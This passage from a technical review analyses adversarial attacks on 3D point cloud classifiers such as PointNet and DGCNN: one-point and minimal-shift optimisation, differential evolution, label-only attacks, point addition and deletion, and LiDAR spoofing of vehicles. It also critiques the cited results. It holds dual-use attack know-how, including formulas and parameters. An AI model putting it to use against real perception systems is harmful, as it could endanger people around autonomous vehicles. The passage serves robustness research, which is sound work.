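Xiang and colleagues conclude that PointNet is more robust than traditional convolutional networks, and they attribute this partly to max pooling. Tan and Kotthaus object that the attack targeted LeNet, so it may have posed little threat to PointNet. They are right, since the experiment only measures how well attacks on LeNet transfer to PointNet. Most of the improvement also came from converting the images to black and white, which removes small changes in brightness. At ε = 0.2, the conversion raised LeNet's own accuracy from 35.5% to 93.3%, and using PointNet instead of LeNet added less than five percentage points.

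The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if robustness depends on the type of change. Max pooling can ignore small changes to many points but is very sensitive to a large change in one. In *On the Lipschitz Continuity of Set Aggregation Functions and Neural Networks*, adding random noise to every item in a dataset of word vectors lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with max pooling and 13.6 with mean pooling, the reverse of the result for one added point. Max pooling's tolerance of random noise doesn't extend to deliberate attacks, as the 16.1% accuracy in Sun and colleagues' experiment shows.

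A fair comparison would train an image network and a point cloud network on the same objects, with the same type of pooling, and attack both with the same search method and equivalent limits. Neither Xiang and colleagues nor Tan and Kotthaus did this, so it remains unclear whether point clouds are inherently more fragile than images.

### Transformers and pretrained models

No published work, including from 2025 and 2026, appears to test a one-point attack on a point cloud transformer or a pretrained 3D model. Attention could in principle give one point as much influence as max pooling does. It computes a weighted average whose weights depend on the points. Each weight is usually e raised to the power of a point's score, divided by the sum of these values over all points. If 1,023 points have a score of 0 and one has a score of 10, that point receives about 96% of the weight. Whether an attacker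 can reach such a score by moving a point depends on the trained network.

The available tests involve other kinds of change. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) reports that adversarial clouds made for DGCNN also fooled two transformers, PCT and Point Transformer, and Mamba3D, which has a different design. But that attack limits how far coordinates can move rather than how many points change.

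*Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* notes that a pretrained model's high accuracy on clean data after adaptation to a new task doesn't guarantee robustness to corrupted data. Pretraining therefore doesn't justify assuming that a model would withstand OPA.

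## How few points are enough if the shifts must be small or the gradients are hidden?

The one-point attack (OPA) fooled PointNet on 98.7% of shapes, but it needed the network's gradients and left the moved point an average of 0.845 from the object. When the shifts must stay small, the attacker needs more points. Kim and colleagues fooled PointNet on 89.4% of ModelNet40 shapes by shifting 36 points on average, with a Hausdorff distance of only 0.0188. Without gradients, one point can still be enough, but less often. In one experiment, differential evolution changed PointNet's classification for 33% of shapes and DGCNN's for 66%.

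### The minimal attack as a formula

The attack of Kim and colleagues looks for a cloud that the network misclassifies, that stays close to the original and that differs from it in as few points as possible. Each point pᵢ has a switch aᵢ, which is 0 or 1, and a movement eᵢ. The changed cloud P′ consists of the points

pᵢ′ = pᵢ + aᵢeᵢ

so a point moves only if its switch is 1. The attacker then solves

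minimise λ₁‖a‖₀ + λ₂D(P, P′) subject to the network giving P and P′ different classes

Here ‖a‖₀ is the number of switches set to 1, and D is the Chamfer or Hausdorff distance. Kim and colleagues chose the weights λ₁ = 0.15 and λ₂ = 50 by testing many values. With these weights, moving one more point is worthwhile only if it reduces D by more than 0.003.

A gradient search needs a quantity that it can lower gradually, so the attack replaces the condition on the classes with a misclassification loss:

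h(P′) = max(0, F_true(P′) − F_other(P′))

F_true is the probability of the true class and F_other is the highest probability among the other classes. If the network gives "lamp" 0.6 and "cup" 0.3, the loss for a lamp is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. Once "cup" overtakes "lamp", the loss is zero and only the other two terms matter. They pull the cloud back towards the original until it reaches the boundary between the classes, where the loss starts to rise again.

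### Relaxing and rounding the switches

There are more than 10⁶⁶ ways to choose 36 points out of 1,024, and for each choice the attacker still has to find the points' new positions. Gradients don't help with the choice because the number of points changes in whole steps. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Kim and colleagues therefore let each switch take any value âᵢ between 0 and 1, and replace the count with the sum of the switches (the l1 norm):

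minimise λ₁Σâᵢ + λ₂D(P, P′) + h(P′)

The sum has a slope of 0.15 for every switch, however small its value, so if moving a point doesn't help, its switch keeps falling until it reaches zero. A sum of squares would leave many switches slightly above zero, because its slope shrinks near zero (to 0.003 for a switch at 0.01).

Each switch starts at either 0.0001 or 0.9999, chosen at random, and the search runs for 250 steps. The attack then rounds every switch that isn't exactly zero up to 1, which can change the cloud considerably. For example, a point with a switch of 0.2 and a movement of 0.05 moves by only 0.01 during the search, but by 0.05 after rounding. The attacker therefore has to test the rounded cloud again. The relaxation also isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible set, so 36 is an upper limit on the number of points needed.

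The printed weights don't quite fit the results. If F is a probability, the misclassification loss can't exceed 1, but the penalty for moving seven points is 7 × 0.15 = 1.05. An attack that minimised the count exactly would therefore leave the cloud unchanged rather than move seven or more points. The average of 36 may come from switches that were small fractions before rounding, or F may stand for raw class scores, which can differ by more than 1. Anyone reimplementing the attack may need to adjust λ₁.

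A simpler approach is to fix the number of points in advance. Naderi and Bajić describe the variable step-size attack, which selects the points with the largest gradients and moves them in steps that shrink as the search progresses. This avoids the relaxation, but the attacker has to guess how many points each shape needs.

### Adding points with the same formula

The formula also covers point addition. The attack copies up to K randomly chosen points and fixes the switches of all the original points at 0, so only the copies can move. After the search, the attack discards the copies whose switches are 0 and adds the others to the cloud. (The printed rule keeps only points with a switch of 1, which would delete the original object, so this is presumably a slip.)

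On PointNet, adding 38 points succeeded on 89.0% of ModelNet40 shapes, and shifting 36 points succeeded on 89.4%. We would expect similar rates with max pooling, because shifting a non-critical point has the same effect as adding one.

### Results on CAD models and real scans

Kim and colleagues tested the shifting attack on five networks, including SpiderCNN and PointASNL, which also use neighbouring points. For real scans, they used the version of ScanObjectNN that includes the background around each object. The version with shifted, rotated and rescaled boxes is harder, although they call the one they used the most challenging.

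| Network | ModelNet40 success (%) | Points | Hausdorff distance | ScanObjectNN success (%) | Points | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 89.38 | 36 | 0.0188 | 91.72 | 34 | 0.0115 |
| PointNet++ | 88.76 | 59 | 0.0355 | 94.05 | 50 | 0.0206 |
| DGCNN | 62.16 | 107 | 0.0354 | 66.46 | 103 | 0.0294 |
| SpiderCNN | 89.92 | 57 | 0.0416 | 86.27 | 57 | 0.0218 |
| PointASNL | 72.16 | 45 | 0.0203 | 55.88 | 47 | 0.0130 |

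For PointNet, the results on scans are about the same as on CAD models, so this weakness is not specific to clean shapes. The attack needed the most points against DGCNN and still failed on more than a third of shapes. OPA fooled DGCNN on 90.9% of shapes with one distant point, so DGCNN evidently handles short shifts much better than long ones.

Of the shifting attacks that Kim and colleagues compared on PointNet, the minimal attack also succeeded most often and moved the fewest points. Xiang and colleagues' attack succeeded on 85.9% of shapes but moved 967 points. Shifting randomly selected points succeeded on 55.6% and moved 413 points.

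The comparison favours the minimal attack in two ways. Several of the other methods were designed to remove points, but Kim and colleagues used them to choose which points to shift. The minimal attack also had a Hausdorff distance more than seven times as large as those of the random method and three methods based on gradients or pooling, which were about 0.0025. This probably explains part of the difference in the number of points.

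### Overlap with critical points

About half of the points that the minimal attack selected were critical points, and about 80% were either critical or among the five nearest neighbours of a critical point. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that their attack finds vulnerable points without using information from the pooling layer.

The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many points were critical. If 200 of the 1,024 points were critical, about 20% of randomly selected points would be critical too. Together with their neighbours, those 200 points could cover most of the cloud. It is also unsurprising that half the selected points weren't critical, since moving a non-critical point outside the upper-bound shape can change the classifier's answer.

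In a second test on ScanObjectNN, Kim and colleagues compared three ways of setting the switches at the start:

| Points selected at the start | Success (%) | Points moved | Chamfer distance | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical points | 88.04 | 29 | 0.000953 | 0.00828 |
| All points | 91.12 | 60 | 0.000115 | 0.00871 |
| Random points | 90.16 | 37 | 0.000109 | 0.00988 |

They conclude that starting from the critical points makes the change more visible, because the Chamfer distance is much larger. But the two distances in that row are inconsistent. If 29 of 1,024 points end up at most 0.00828 from the object, the Chamfer distance can be at most about 0.00023. Averaging over many shapes could raise this limit, but probably not by the factor of four needed to match the reported value. The correct value may well be 0.0000953, which would make this change the least visible of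 the three.

The success rates are too close to show which of the three is best. The random start reached 90.16% here but 91.72% in the main experiment, so about three quarters of its lead over the critical points could be ordinary variation between runs.

### Many short shifts or one long shift

The Hausdorff distance for OPA is about 45 times that of the minimal attack (0.845 against 0.0188). Tan and Kotthaus list both results in the same table, but the objects may have been scaled to different sizes. Tan and Kotthaus scale each axis to the range from −1 to 1, a length of 2. Kim and colleagues scale the shapes to a "unit cube", which normally has sides of length 1. If theirs does, the minimal attack's distance becomes 0.0376 on the larger scale, and the ratio falls to about 22.

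However, Kim and colleagues also say they follow the original PointNet setup, which fits each shape into a sphere of radius 1, so "unit cube" may be a loose description of the same scale. Either way, the single point ends up much farther from the object.

A simple approximation shows why fewer points have to move farther. For small shifts, the effects of the moved points on the class scores roughly add up. Suppose the true class leads by m, and each of k points lowers this lead by s for every unit it moves. The points then have to move a distance of

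r = m / (ks)

With a lead of 1 and s = 2, one point must move 0.5, ten points 0.05 each, and 36 points about 0.014 each. In practice some points have more effect than others, and an attacker uses those first, so doubling the number of points doesn't quite halve the distance each must move.

The two papers' apparent fit to the formula is mostly a coincidence. Although 36 × 0.0188 is 0.68, not far from 0.845, 0.0188 is the distance of only the farthest of the 36 points. Based on the Chamfer distance, the average point was only about 0.0044 from the object. Tang and colleagues' two-point attack doesn't fit the formula either, with a reported distance of only 0.061. Choosing points better can therefore reduce the number needed without requiring very long shifts.

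In *Nudge Attacks on Point-Cloud DNNs*, Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off within a single setup. Their motivation was physical, since an attacker who uses lasers to create false points in a LiDAR scan needs a laser or mirror for each one. They cite earlier work that could reliably produce about 60 points.

Their gradient-based attack first moves all the points and notes which ones move the most. It then returns to the original cloud and moves only those, by a fixed step size in the direction given by the sign of the gradient. When Zhao and colleagues tuned the attack on ModelNet10, a ten-class version of the dataset, the best step size was 0.5 for one point, 0.1 for ten and 0.05 for 150. The results for PointNet on ModelNet40 were:

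| Points moved | Success (%) | l2 norm of the change | Typical shift per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00 | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| 10 | 61.65 | 2.13 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 93.75 | 3.42 | 0.34 |
| 150 | 97.42 | 5.29 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 98.16 | 8.74 | 0.62 |

The last column gives the typical shift per point, which is the l2 norm divided by the square root of the number of points. Increasing the number of points from one to 100 cut the typical shift to a fifth and nearly quadrupled the success rate. Beyond 100 points, the success rate hardly rose and the shifts became longer again, probably because the attack doesn't penalise distance. All of these shifts are far longer than those in the minimal attack.

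Zhao and colleagues also moved one randomly chosen point by random noise of about the same size. This changed the answer for 12.01% of shapes, about half the rate of the one-point gradient attack. A large shift can therefore fool the network fairly often even when both the point and the direction are random.

### Differential evolution on a single point

The second nudge attack applies differential evolution, the search behind the one-pixel attack, directly to point clouds, including with a limit of one point. Naderi and Bajić describe it as a genetic algorithm, which is a related method. The attack needs only the class probabilities, so it is black-box in the sense used for the one-pixel attack. (Zhao and colleagues call it grey-box.)

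The search uses 100 candidates and runs for ten generations. Zhao and colleagues don't report the number of queries, but these settings allow about 1,100, including those for the first set of candidates. A targeted one-pixel attack can take up to about 40,000 queries. Zhao and colleagues found that their search converged within a few generations and that longer runs added little.

The printed algorithm also differs slightly from the one-pixel attack's. It creates each new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two others to the best candidate so far, whereas Su and colleagues added it to a random one. Using the best candidate usually speeds up the search but makes it more likely to get stuck near one solution.

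The untargeted success rates on ModelNet40, in percent, were:

| Points moved | PointNet, gradients | PointNet, differential evolution | DGCNN, gradients | DGCNN, differential evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.00 | 32.67 | 36.54 | 66.33 |
| 10 | 61.65 | 63.36 | 90.00 | 87.12 |
| 150 | 97.42 | 89.10 | 97.31 | 97.02 |

With one point, differential evolution worked better than gradients on both networks, and also on ModelNet10. With 150 points, it fell behind gradients on PointNet. This makes sense because moving one point means searching only three coordinates, and random jumps can carry the point out of places where the gradient is zero. OPA relied on random noise for the same reason. Moving 150 points means searching 450 coordinates, and 100 candidates cover that space very thinly.

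These rates may include shapes that the network had already misclassified. Judging by the drop in accuracy, the one-point search fooled PointNet on roughly 30% of the shapes it had classified correctly and DGCNN on roughly 69%. PointNet's rate is similar to the one-pixel attack's 23% to 35% on clean CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is loose, though, because a pixel's colour has a limited range and Zhao and colleagues don't report how far this search moved the point. Naderi and Bajić note that a single point sometimes works when it is far from the object's surface.

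OPA fooled PointNet about three times as often, but access to gradients can't be the whole reason. The nudge attack also used gradients but reached a success rate of only 25%. When the target was a random wrong class, differential evolution succeeded on 19.84% of shapes, almost the same as OPA's 20.9%. The networks may also have differed.

Zhao and colleagues found DGCNN easier to fool than PointNet, while OPA and the minimal attack both succeeded more often on PointNet. They attribute their result to PointNet sampling points locally, which limits how far a change spreads. That describes PointNet++ better than the original PointNet. They took their networks from a software library, and the one they call PointNet may have grouped neighbouring points. If so, its 32.67% isn't comparable with OPA's 98.7%.

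### Attacks that see only the label

A classifier may return only the predicted class, without any probabilities. Differential evolution then has nothing to rank its candidates by until one of them changes the answer. *3DHacker* introduced an attack for this label-only setting, and Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Attacks on 3D Point Clouds*, developed it further. Their attack starts with a cloud that the network already puts in the wrong class and moves it as close as possible to the original:

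1. Mix the original shape with shapes from the target class, and keep the mixture that reaches the target class with the least distortion.
2. Move this mixture straight towards the original until it is just on the target side of the class boundary.
3. Try small random changes and record whether each one keeps the target label. The average of these changes, with a minus sign for those that lose the label, gives an approximate direction away from the boundary.
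4. Use this direction to follow the boundary to a position closer to the original, then repeat from step 3.

An attacker can mix two images by averaging their pixel values, but points in two clouds have no natural pairing, so averaging their coordinates distorts both shapes. Liu and colleagues instead link each point to its ten nearest neighbours, separate the broad shape from the fine detail, and mix the two parts with different weights. In a comparison on PointNet, this raised the success rate from 82.4% to 100%.

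The attack took an average of 2,405 queries on PointNet, 2,800 on PointNet++ and 2,660 on DGCNN. On PointNet, its success depended on the number of queries as follows:

| Queries allowed | Success (%) | Hausdorff distance, unsquared |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.4 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 94.2 | 0.15 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0.12 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 0.10 |

Liu and colleagues define the Hausdorff distance with squared distances, so the last column gives the square roots of their figures. The initial search takes only 124 queries on average and ends with the cloud already in the target class. The failures at 500 queries may therefore include clouds that were still too distorted to count as successes.

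The stated settings would also require far more queries than the reported average. The attack uses 30√t queries to estimate the direction in round t, which adds up to about 20,000 over the stated 100 rounds. On PointNet, it averaged 2,281 queries after the initial search, enough for only about 23 rounds, so most runs presumably stopped early.

Hiding the probabilities therefore doesn't prevent an attack, but this method moves every point. Liu and colleagues compare it with SI-Adv, an attack that uses the network's scores. Both succeeded on all the PointNet shapes tested, and the label-only attack had the smaller Hausdorff distance (0.11 against 0.21 after taking square roots). Neither result shows how often an attacker who sees only labels could succeed with one point. A one-point version would need a mixing step that leaves all the other points in place.

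*NoPain* (2025) notes that most black-box work on point clouds uses transfer instead, where the attacker builds the example on another network. *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Dinesh, 2022) looks for vulnerable points without using a network. It combines 14 geometric features of a cloud in a linear regression to predict which points matter most to a classifier. Across four networks, the predictions were much better than random and comparable to white-box selection. An attacker could use them to choose a point before making any queries, but would still have to find out where to move it.

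## What can an attacker do by adding or removing points?

Adding points can fool a classifier about as well as shifting them, but removing points usually takes many more changes. Xiang and colleagues made PointNet output a chosen wrong class in every trial by adding an average of 51 points to a cloud of 1,024. In *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) deleted 200 carefully chosen points, and PointNet still classified 44.3% of the shapes correctly.

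### The shifting baseline

Xiang and colleagues describe their work as the first extensive study of attacks on networks that process 3D data directly. They took 25 test shapes from each of the ten largest classes in ModelNet40 and aimed each shape at the other nine classes, which makes 2,250 targeted attacks. The attacks are white-box and minimise

f(P′) + λD(P, P′)

Here f is how far the target class's score falls below the highest score among the other classes, and it is zero once the target leads. D measures the size of the change. The change becomes obvious if the weight λ is too small, and the attack fails if λ is too large. For shifted points and scattered additions, a ten-step search tunes λ for each shape and keeps the smallest change that worked.

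Shifting existing points succeeded in all 2,250 attacks. The average l2 norm was 0.303, which comes to about 0.009 per point when the change is spread over 1,024 points. For the hardest pair of classes it was 0.467, compared with 0.087 for the easiest. (The success rate of 85.9% that Kim and colleagues list for this attack presumably comes from a different setup.)

### Three ways of adding points

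An added point can go anywhere, so the attack needs a sensible starting position. Xiang and colleagues start scattered additions, which they call independent points, as copies of existing critical points and use gradients to move them. The attack discards copies that barely move because they don't change the shape. Critical points are good starting positions in a max-pooling network because a copy's value already equals the maximum for some feature, so even a small move can raise that maximum. A copy of a non-critical point would have a gradient of zero.

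Adding scattered points made the classifier output the target class every time, whether D was the Hausdorff or the Chamfer distance. Harder targets mainly required larger distances. With the Hausdorff distance, the attack added 93 points for the easiest pair of classes and 99 for the hardest, but the distance rose from about 0.017 to 0.145 (after taking square roots).

The other two kinds of addition keep the new points together. One adds clusters, which are compact groups of 32 points meant to look like small balls attached to the original object. For a cluster, D combines the largest distance between any two of its points with the Chamfer distance to the original object. The other kind adds small objects, in this case airplanes of 64 points shrunk to three tenths of their normal size. Xiang and colleagues chose airplanes to imitate small drones hovering around the original object. For an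 airplane, D combines the change to its shape, measured by the l2 norm, with the Chamfer distance to the original object.

Both attacks get their starting positions from the class they are aiming for:

1. Pick eight random objects from the target class and take the 32 critical points of each that supply the most maxima.
2. Group these 256 points with DBSCAN, a method that finds densely packed points and discards isolated ones.
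3. Keep the largest one, two or three groups. A cluster starts with the points of a group, and an airplane starts at its centre.
4. Adjust all the added points with gradients.

The average results were:

| Shapes added | Points in clusters | Success (%) | Width of a cluster | Points in airplanes | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 78.8 | 0.54 | 64 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 64 | 98.2 | 0.31 | 128 | 93.8 |
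| 3 | 96 | 99.3 | 0.18 | 192 | 97.3 |

A single cluster had to spread over more than a quarter of the unit ball's width, so it hardly looked like a small attached object. It also almost always failed for some targets, with a success rate of 4% for the hardest pair of classes. Adding three airplanes worked on only 56% of shapes for its hardest pair. The abstract gives a success rate above 99% for all targeted attacks, but the average for the airplane attack never reached that level.

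Adding scattered points fooled the classifier every time, using about half as many points as adding three clusters. PointNet's features respond to different regions of space, so a tight cluster can probably raise only a few of them, while an attacker can place each scattered point where it has the most effect.

These attacks penalise distance but don't cap it. *Adversarial Attack by Limited Point Cloud Surface Modifications* (2021) introduced an untargeted attack that adds points and caps both their number and their distance from their starting positions.

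### Deletion as a move to the centre

Xiang and colleagues ruled out removal, but Zheng and colleagues made it the basis of a method for measuring how much each point matters. They define the contribution of a point pᵢ as

L(P \ {pᵢ}) − L(P)

where L is the loss, which is high when the network gives the true class a low probability. A positive contribution means that the network does worse without the point. Deleting every possible set of points to find the worst one would take far too long, and gradients can't help directly because a point is either in the cloud or not.

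Zheng and colleagues therefore move points gradually to the centre of the cloud instead of deleting them. They define the centre by the median x, y and z coordinates, and argue that a point there carries almost no information about the shape. To check this, they created thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 points in one and moving the same 100 points to the centre in the other. PointNet gave both clouds the same class in more than 95% of pairs.

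The score follows from the slope of the loss along the line from the centre c to the point. If r is the point's distance from the centre, the slope is

∂L/∂r = Σⱼ (∂L/∂xⱼ)(xⱼ − cⱼ)/r

where j runs over the three coordinates. Moving the point inwards by a small distance δ changes the loss by about −δ ∂L/∂r. The whole way to the centre is r, so a straight-line estimate of the full change is −r ∂L/∂r. Zheng and colleagues also rescale distance, using ρ = r^(−α) in place of r. By the chain rule, and leaving out a constant, the slope along ρ gives the saliency score

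sᵢ = −rᵢ^(1+α) ∂L/∂rᵢ

They set α to 1, so the score is −r² ∂L/∂r. A point 0.9 from the centre scores nine times as high as a point 0.3 away with the same ∂L/∂r.

We can apply this to the four-point cloud used earlier, where the network outputs "lamp" if the maximum of x + z is larger than the maximum of 2y. We take the loss to be the maximum of 2y minus the maximum of x + z and, for simplicity, put the centre at (0, 0, 0).

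| Point | x, y, z | Score at the start | Score after deleting p₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | +0.81 | – |
| p₂ | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| p₃ | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0 | +0.38 |
| p₄ | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting p₁ alone leaves the answer at "lamp", but p₃ now supplies the first maximum, and deleting it as well changes the answer to "cup". The original scores gave no hint of this, because p₃ and p₄ both started at zero. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues delete only five points at a time and recalculate the scores after each round. (The printed algorithm has the instructions for deleting the highest and the lowest scores the wrong way round.)

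### How many points had to go

The accuracies on ModelNet40 after deleting 200 of the 1,024 points, in percent, were:

| Network | Random points | Highest saliency scores |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.7 | 44.3 |
| PointNet++ | 88 to 90 | 58.5 |
| DGCNN | 89 to 91 | 64.2 |

Deleting the PointNet points that supply the most maxima lowered the accuracy to 58.1%. Deleting points by saliency lowered it further because saliency also accounts for how the maxima affect the answer. The difference was larger on handwritten digits converted to point clouds, where accuracy fell to 49.2% with saliency but only to 80.0% with the maxima. Zheng and colleagues had to delete about 600 points to bring PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 close to zero. Deleting the same number at random left it above 80%.

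Deleting the points with the lowest scores instead raised PointNet's accuracy to 91.4%. This can't be used to clean up clouds before classifying them, though, because calculating the loss requires the true class.

Deleting many points can also change what the object is. The deleted points tended to form whole parts, such as the base of a lamp, and Zheng and colleagues note that people would also recognise some of the remaining clouds as other objects. The network's new label may be reasonable in these cases, so part of the drop in accuracy may not be a failure of the network.

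Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness of 3D Deep Learning in an Adversarial Setting*, looked instead for the smallest set of points whose deletion changes the classifier's prediction. Their method goes through the critical points one by one and deletes each point whose removal doesn't raise the probability of the true class. Once the prediction changes, the method tries putting each deleted point back and leaves it in place if the prediction stays wrong. It repeats this process in different orders until time runs out. Finding the smallest set is guaranteed only if the method tries every possible order, and the limit of five seconds per ModelNet40 shape is too short for that.

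In one example, deleting 32 of 2,048 points made PointNet classify a person in a winter coat as a plant. In another, 26 points were enough to turn a car into a sofa. Most shapes needed far more. The accuracies of PointNet on 200 shapes from each dataset, in percent, were:

| Dataset and method | No deletion | 25% deleted | 50% deleted | 75% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, critical points | 82.5 | 17.9 | 4.1 | 0 |
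| ModelNet40, random points | 82.5 | 79.4 | 78.2 | 74.3 |
| KITTI, critical points | 73.0 | 49.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| KITTI, random points | 73.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 | 68.5 |

About a quarter of the points in a cloud were critical, but deleting a quarter of the cloud didn't reduce accuracy to zero. Wicker and Kwiatkowska explain that deleting a critical point can make another point critical, as happened with p₃ in the four-point cloud. They state in their abstract that deleting 6.5% of the input can reduce accuracy to 0%, but this result is for VoxNet, which divides space into small cubes, not for PointNet.

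Wicker and Kwiatkowska cut 5,000 objects out of KITTI, a dataset of LiDAR scans recorded from a car. The network classified each object as car, truck or other, so each object had only two possible wrong labels. This may be why PointNet kept more of its accuracy on KITTI than on ModelNet40.

The attack also works without access to PointNet's weights. An attacker can delete one point at a time and check whether the output changes, which normally happens only if the point is critical. On KITTI, this took 24 seconds per object instead of five.

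*Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) also reports that PointNet withstood the random loss of up to 200 points but not the loss of points chosen by an attacker. Deleting 100 or 200 points has since become a standard test, which Naderi and Bajić list as Drop100 and Drop200.

### Choosing the points without the target network

Naderi and Dinesh predict vulnerable points from 14 geometric features, including a point's distance from the centre, the number of neighbours within 0.1, and its distance from the average position of its neighbours, which tends to be large at edges and corners. They fitted the feature weights to the saliency scores of PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN and averaged the results. They did not use the fourth network, PointConv, in the fitting. The attacker therefore needs some networks to fit the weights but never has to query the target.

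The success rates on ModelNet40, in percent, were:

| Network | Points deleted | White-box saliency | Predicted from geometry | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 100 | 39.98 | 21.80 | 13.82 |
| PointNet | 200 | 66.97 | 38.13 | 14.10 |
| PointNet++ | 200 | 38.17 | 25.66 | 11.39 |
| DGCNN | 200 | 43.47 | 35.11 | 11.33 |
| PointConv | 100 | 22.01 | 18.09 | 11.01 |
| PointConv | 200 | 35.86 | 30.09 | 11.89 |

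These rates appear to include shapes that the networks had already misclassified. PointConv's accuracy without an attack was 88.47%, so an attack on it would have a "success rate" of 11.53% even without deleting any points. Deleting 100 predicted points lowered its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, compared with 10.5 for the white-box choice and no measurable change for random deletion.

When Naderi and Dinesh predicted which 200 points had the highest saliency scores, just over half of their choices were correct. Part of this agreement is built in, because the score multiplies the slope by a power of the distance from the centre, and that distance is one of the 14 features. The prediction is still useful to an attacker because it takes 0.06 seconds per cloud instead of 1.41, and the predicted points work slightly better against other networks than points chosen with a different network's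 true scores. For example, 100 points chosen with PointNet's true scores succeeded on 17.0% of shapes against DGCNN, while those chosen by a regression fitted to PointNet alone succeeded on 21.1%.

### The same number of changed points

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *PointCert*, compared all three types of attack at equal numbers of changed points. They define the number of changes as

d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|

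where P ∩ P′ is the set of points that both clouds share. In a cloud of 10,000 points, one shift gives 10,000 − 9,999 = 1, and one addition gives 10,001 − 10,000 = 1. One removal also gives 1, so all three count equally.

They tested ModelNet40 clouds of this size, using Xiang and colleagues' methods for adding and shifting points and a separate method for deleting them. Adding or shifting a single point substantially lowered the accuracy of an undefended network. For the same number of changed points, every classifier they tested, with or without a defence, was much more accurate under deletion than under the other attacks.

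Removal is clearly weaker than addition or shifting, which are harder to rank against each other. On a pure max-pooling network, shifting is at least as strong as addition if the cloud has a non-critical point. Kim and colleagues' minimal attack worked about equally well with either.

The benchmark by Ji and colleagues, which sets a different limit for each type of attack, seems to contradict this. They created all the attacks on their own PointNet and then used them against eight separately trained networks. Averaging their results for the eight undefended networks gives:

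| Attack | Limit | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.1 |
| Removal (Zheng and colleagues) | 200 points | 70.7 |
| Addition (Xiang and colleagues) | 100 points | 79.9 |
| Weakest shift (Xiang and colleagues) | 0.16 per coordinate | 87.8 |
| Strongest shift (PGD) | 0.16 per coordinate | 21.9 |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method that takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the cloud back whenever it exceeds the limit. The choice of shifting attack mattered far more than the choice between adding and removing points.

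Removal lowered accuracy here by 18.4 percentage points and addition by 9.2, partly because removal had twice the budget. The effect per point was the same. The attacks also had to carry over to other networks, which probably favours removal. Deleting the legs of a chair takes away information that any network could use, while an added point is in a position chosen for one particular PointNet. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, only 3.6% to 8.9% of the clouds with scattered additions fooled PointNet++ or DGCNN.

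### Why removing one point rarely works

No published attack that removes a single point appears to come close to the 98.7% success rate of the one-point attack (OPA) on PointNet. This can't be due to a poor search method, since an attacker could try removing each point in turn.

Max pooling limits the effect of deleting a point. Deleting a critical point lowers each maximum it supplied to the next-largest value, and on a densely sampled surface a nearby point usually has a similar value. For the feature x + z from the four-point example, if the nearest remaining point is 0.04 away, the maximum falls by at most 0.04 × √2, or about 0.057. Moving a point outwards has no such limit. If the point moves 16 units in the right direction, the same feature rises by more than 22.

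Removing one point can therefore change the predicted class only if the shape is already close to a boundary between classes, or if the point is isolated, with no similar neighbour. Changing the class by removing a point is even harder in a denser cloud, because the gaps between points are smaller. Adding a point is no less effective in a denser cloud, because the point only needs to exceed the current maximum. This is consistent with the large effect Zhang, Jia and colleagues found when they added one point to a cloud of 10,000.

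### False and missing LiDAR points

All of these attacks edit a file. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that how to add such points in the real world is still an open question. Research on LiDAR sensors gives a partial answer, showing that interference with a sensor's signals can create false points or suppress real ones.

The number of points an attacker can add or remove is no longer the main obstacle. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the earliest attacks injected a few hundred points, while the strongest current one can compromise 99% of the points within an angle of 83°, or about 7,000 points. The strongest removal attack can erase almost every point within 80°. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) used electromagnetic interference instead of lasers to remove points, inject false ones and switch sensors off. It tested five LiDARs and five models, and reports five times as many fake points as earlier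 work.

Many of these demonstrations target object detectors, which find objects in a full scan. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks, describes PLA-LiDAR, which injected thousands of points into rotating LiDARs to attack 3D object detection. The survey also covers attacks that hide objects from newer LiDARs, even though these sensors vary the timing of their pulses and mark each pulse to distinguish it from other signals. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites earlier evidence that such protections don't reliably stop a system from missing pedestrians.

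Other studies attack localisation, the process by which a vehicle works out its own position. *SLAMSpoof* attacked moving vehicles that locate themselves by comparing successive scans. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) used changing patterns of false points to mislead systems that map their surroundings while locating themselves. This attack also worked in cities and indoors, where earlier attacks often failed because the system could still locate itself from the many real features.

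It is less clear how practical these attacks are. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) notes that laser spoofing requires precise aiming and timing and continuous interaction with the sensor, which is hard to keep up against a moving vehicle. *PhantomLiDAR* reports that its electromagnetic attacks need little aiming and work on moving targets.

No one seems to have physically demonstrated an addition or removal attack on a classifier like PointNet. Wicker and Kwiatkowska's test on KITTI comes closest, but they deleted points from recorded scans in software. Fooling a detector is weak evidence that a similar attack would fool a classifier, because a detector can fail by not finding the object at all.

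Distance would also be a problem for OPA, because a system that cuts a car out of the scan before classifying it would probably discard a point far from the car. OPA's shapes are at most 2 units wide, so for a car 4 metres long, one unit is about 2 metres. At that scale, the moved point would be an average of 1.7 metres from the car for PointNet and 32 metres for PointNet++.

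## How do attacks that move many points stay inconspicuous and carry over to other models?

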